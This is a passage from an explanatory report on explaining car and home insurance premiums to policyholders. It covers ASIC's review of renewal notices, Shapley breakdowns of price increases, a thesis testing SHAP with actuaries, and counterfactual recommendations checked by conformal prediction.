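The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more relevant to policyholders. Its Article 22 protects people against solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Some readers also find support for a right to an explanation in Recital 71, but this reading is disputed. An insurer therefore cannot assume that the law requires it to send policyholders a list of SHAP values, or that such a list would meet a legal duty.

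### Renewal notices in Australia

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has no power to set premiums, but it can act against unfair or misleading information about them. For *Road testing transparency in car insurance premiums* (2026), it examined documents that eight car insurance brands, which together have about 72% of the market, had sent to 320 customers. None explained in its quotes or renewal notices which key factors had affected the premium. Two gave no reason for the change in price since the previous year, and the other six gave only generic reasons.

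In a survey of 2,039 consumers for the same report, 40% recalled receiving a reason for a premium increase. Of these, 73% had received a generic reason, typically rising costs, so only about 11% of all respondents recalled anything more specific. A press release from ASIC (2026) wrongly gives the 73% as a share of all consumers.

Home insurers have drawn similar criticism. *Home insurers fail to explain renewal price rises, CHOICE and FRLC find* (Libatique, 2026) reports that two consumer organisations reviewed 52 renewal notices and found that none adequately explained a premium increase. According to *ASIC turns up heat on cash settlements, car renewals and “disaster chasers”* (Insurance Business, 2026), an ASIC commissioner told the industry's annual gathering in November 2026 that insurers were still getting the fundamentals wrong.

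The industry's code already requires renewal notices to compare the premium with last year's and explain the calculation. The Australian Treasury is preparing an options paper on pricing transparency. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Government needs to rein in poor insurance pricing practices* calls for a law requiring insurers to break each premium down into its main components and give customers a tailored reason for any increase.

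### Explaining why a premium went up

An ordinary SHAP explanation would not meet that demand, because it compares a policyholder with the portfolio, not with the same policyholder a year earlier. Suppose an insurer uses the B-only tariff from the toy portfolio. Last year, a driver at a low bonus-malus level paid €120, based on 8 claims per 100 years at €1,500 each. Since then, the driver has moved to a high level after an accident, and the average claim has risen 8% to €1,620. At 16 claims per 100 years, the new premium is €259.

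The average premium in the portfolio is now €162. Interventional SHAP therefore attributes €97 to the high level and nothing to repair costs, which have raised everyone's premium. This explains why the driver pays more than average, but not why the bill rose by €139.

To explain the increase, the insurer can apply the Shapley value to the two things that changed:

| Order of the changes | Due to the bonus-malus level | Due to claim costs |
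|---|---|---|
| Level first | €120.00 | €19.20 |
| Claim costs first | €129.60 | €9.60 |
| Average | €124.80 | €14.40 |

The renewal notice could then say that about €125 of the increase comes from the accident and €14 from more expensive claims. If the insurer has also retrained its model, the new tariff is a third change in the same calculation.

Even this breakdown covers only the technical price. In ASIC's survey, 31% of the consumers who contacted their insurer about the renewal got a lower premium without changing their cover or excess. In the home insurance review, one policyholder received a higher quote for renewing than for buying the same cover as a new customer. The expected claims are the same in both cases, so explaining the claims model can't account for the difference. An honest breakdown needs a separate line for margins and discounts.

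A SHAP chart of predicted claims would not show some of the simplest ways to pay less, because they are outside the model. Most of the brands in ASIC's review charged more for monthly instalments, and their customers could save 10–20% by paying annually.

### A test with 40 actuaries

There is little evidence on whether explanations help the people who read them. In *Situation Awareness-Based Evaluation Framework for Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, a thesis from the University of Technology Sydney, Wu (2024) tested SHAP with a questionnaire for 40 actuaries. They saw explanations of a GLM fitted to a million simulated policies, which predicts the number of motor claims from six inputs.

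All participants saw the charts in the same order. A permutation chart and then a SHAP chart showed the importance of the inputs, and ICE curves and then SHAP values showed the inputs' effects on the prediction. Participants rated their own understanding along the way and took a quiz with statements such as "As the car weight increases, it is likely to have more claims". Each correct answer earned ten points.

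The participants did not report a significant improvement in their understanding of which inputs matter (p = 0.16) or how they affect the prediction (p = 0.37). In the quiz, the average scores for the two importance charts differed by 4.1 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The average scores for the two effect charts differed by 5.9 points, or just over half a question (p = 0.0005).

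Wu interprets this last result as favouring SHAP, but the thesis describes the test inconsistently. It introduces the difference with the ICE score first and the SHAP score second. If Wu subtracted the scores in that order, the actuaries did better with the ICE curves. The result is therefore good evidence that the scores differed, but not that SHAP helped.

The study had no control group, and SHAP always came second, so practice or fatigue may have affected the scores. The reported tests have 28 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 29 participants, not 40. The model was a GLM, whose coefficients actuaries can already read, so SHAP had little to add. The results might differ with boosted trees, or with policyholders, who have no actuarial training.

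### What would lower the premium

A SHAP value does not show how much a policyholder would save if one feature changed, as with the new French car. In the toy tariff with an interaction, SHAP attributes €138 of the young driver's €360 premium to the high bonus-malus level, but with a low level the driver would pay €120 and save €240.

*From Explaining to Enabling* finds the same problem in its flood insurance model, which predicts the loss ratio (damage divided by insured value) for properties that have had a claim. For one owner, the prediction is 0.40. Four of the ten largest SHAP contributions are for features the owner can change. These contributions add up to only −0.002, even though changing those features can lower the prediction to between 0.17 and 0.34. LIME's list for this owner omits whether the building is elevated, although three of the four recommended changes involve elevation.

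The paper recommends counterfactual explanations, which state a small change that would bring the prediction down to a target. If h is the model, x the current policy and u the target, the search looks for a policy x′ that minimises

$$\ell\big(h(x'),u\big)+C\,\theta(x',x)$$

Here ℓ is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the target, θ is the distance between the two policies, and C sets how much that distance counts. The search may change only what the policyholder controls, such as whether the contents of a house are kept upstairs, and not fixed features such as the building's age.

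An insurer does not need a search algorithm when there are few options. The paper's second example, a model of claim frequency based on driving data, has three changeable inputs: the rush-hour pattern (four values), hard acceleration (yes or no) and hard braking (yes or no). These allow 16 combinations, so the insurer can price them all and show the customer the cheapest.

### Whether to trust a recommendation

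A lower prediction may be wrong, especially for unusual policies. *From Explaining to Enabling* therefore adds a reliability test based on conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around new predictions:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and predict the outcomes in a second part.
2. Divide each error by the typical error for similar cases, and find the value q that 80% of these scaled errors do not exceed.
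3. For a recommended policy x′ with typical error σ̂(x′), compute the upper bound h(x′) + qσ̂(x′).
4. Accept the recommendation only if this bound is no higher than the target.

The next table shows four recommendations for another flood policyholder. The house has no basement and is not elevated, and all its contents are on the lowest floor. The predicted loss ratio is 0.46 and the target is about 0.41.

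| Change | Predicted loss ratio | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Elevate the building | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Move some contents to upper floors | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Do both | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Elevate the building and add a finished basement | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Moving some contents upstairs appears to reduce the loss ratio by a third, but the upper bound for the new ratio is 0.56, which is above the original prediction. None of the four changes passes the test. The paper still ranks the last two above the others because their bounds are lower.

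The last recommendation shows why a low bound is not enough. It is hard to see how a new basement would protect a house from flooding. The model has learned that claims on houses with finished basements tend to have lower loss ratios, perhaps because these houses are insured for more. The paper itself questions another result, that elevating the building helps less than moving the contents, and suggests that too few buildings in the training data were elevated (14%). Counterfactuals can reveal faults in a model, but an insurer should have an expert review them before they reach a customer.

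For the driving data, the paper used 98,058 synthetic policies modelled on a Canadian insurance programme. One driver has a predicted frequency of 22%, and the target is 20%:

| Change | Predicted frequency | Upper bound | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 39% | – |
| No hard acceleration | 18% | 35% | No |
| No hard acceleration or braking | 12% | 24% | No |
| No hard braking or rush-hour driving | 10% | 20% | Yes |
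| No hard acceleration or braking, and driving in the morning rush hour instead of the evening | 7% | 18% | Yes |

The paper compared four search methods on 1,000 test policies. Only 0.2% to 3.8% of their recommendations passed the test at 80% confidence. Those that passed changed 2.7 inputs on average and lowered the predicted frequency by 61%. Without the test, the figures were 1.4 inputs and 26%.

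These low pass rates partly reflect how the test treats rare claims. Most policies have no claims in a year, so the error usually equals the prediction, and the upper bound is about twice the prediction. To pass, a recommendation therefore has to bring the prediction down to about half the target, but the searches look for small changes that just reach the target.

A recommendation can also fail to lower a driver's true claim frequency to the target of 20% even though the observed outcome would probably meet it. Under a Poisson model, a driver with a true frequency of 22% has an 80% chance of a year without claims, which would meet the target. At a true frequency of 12%, the chance is 89%. One year's claims therefore reveal little about whether a driver has become safer, and the paper acknowledges that its guarantee concerns the observed outcome and not the underlying risk.

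The guarantee is also weaker than "80% confidence" suggests. It applies to policies drawn at random, not to a policy that a search has selected for its low prediction. It ensures only that at most 20% of all policies both pass the test and exceed the target. If half of all policies pass, up to 40% of those could exceed the target, and if fewer than a fifth pass, all of them could.

A correct calculation matters more for the premium than this test does. If the insurer charges what its tariff predicts, a driver who stops braking hard gets the lower price whether or not accidents become rarer. But if claims do not fall, the discount may disappear when the insurer next updates the model, so the insurer should state how long the quoted saving will last.

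Recommendations can also be unfair or invite abuse. Two owners may get the same advice to elevate their houses when only one can afford it. A policyholder who learns which answers lower the premium may change the answers without changing the risk. Insurers therefore have more reason to offer advice about things they can verify, such as recorded braking, than about details that customers report themselves.
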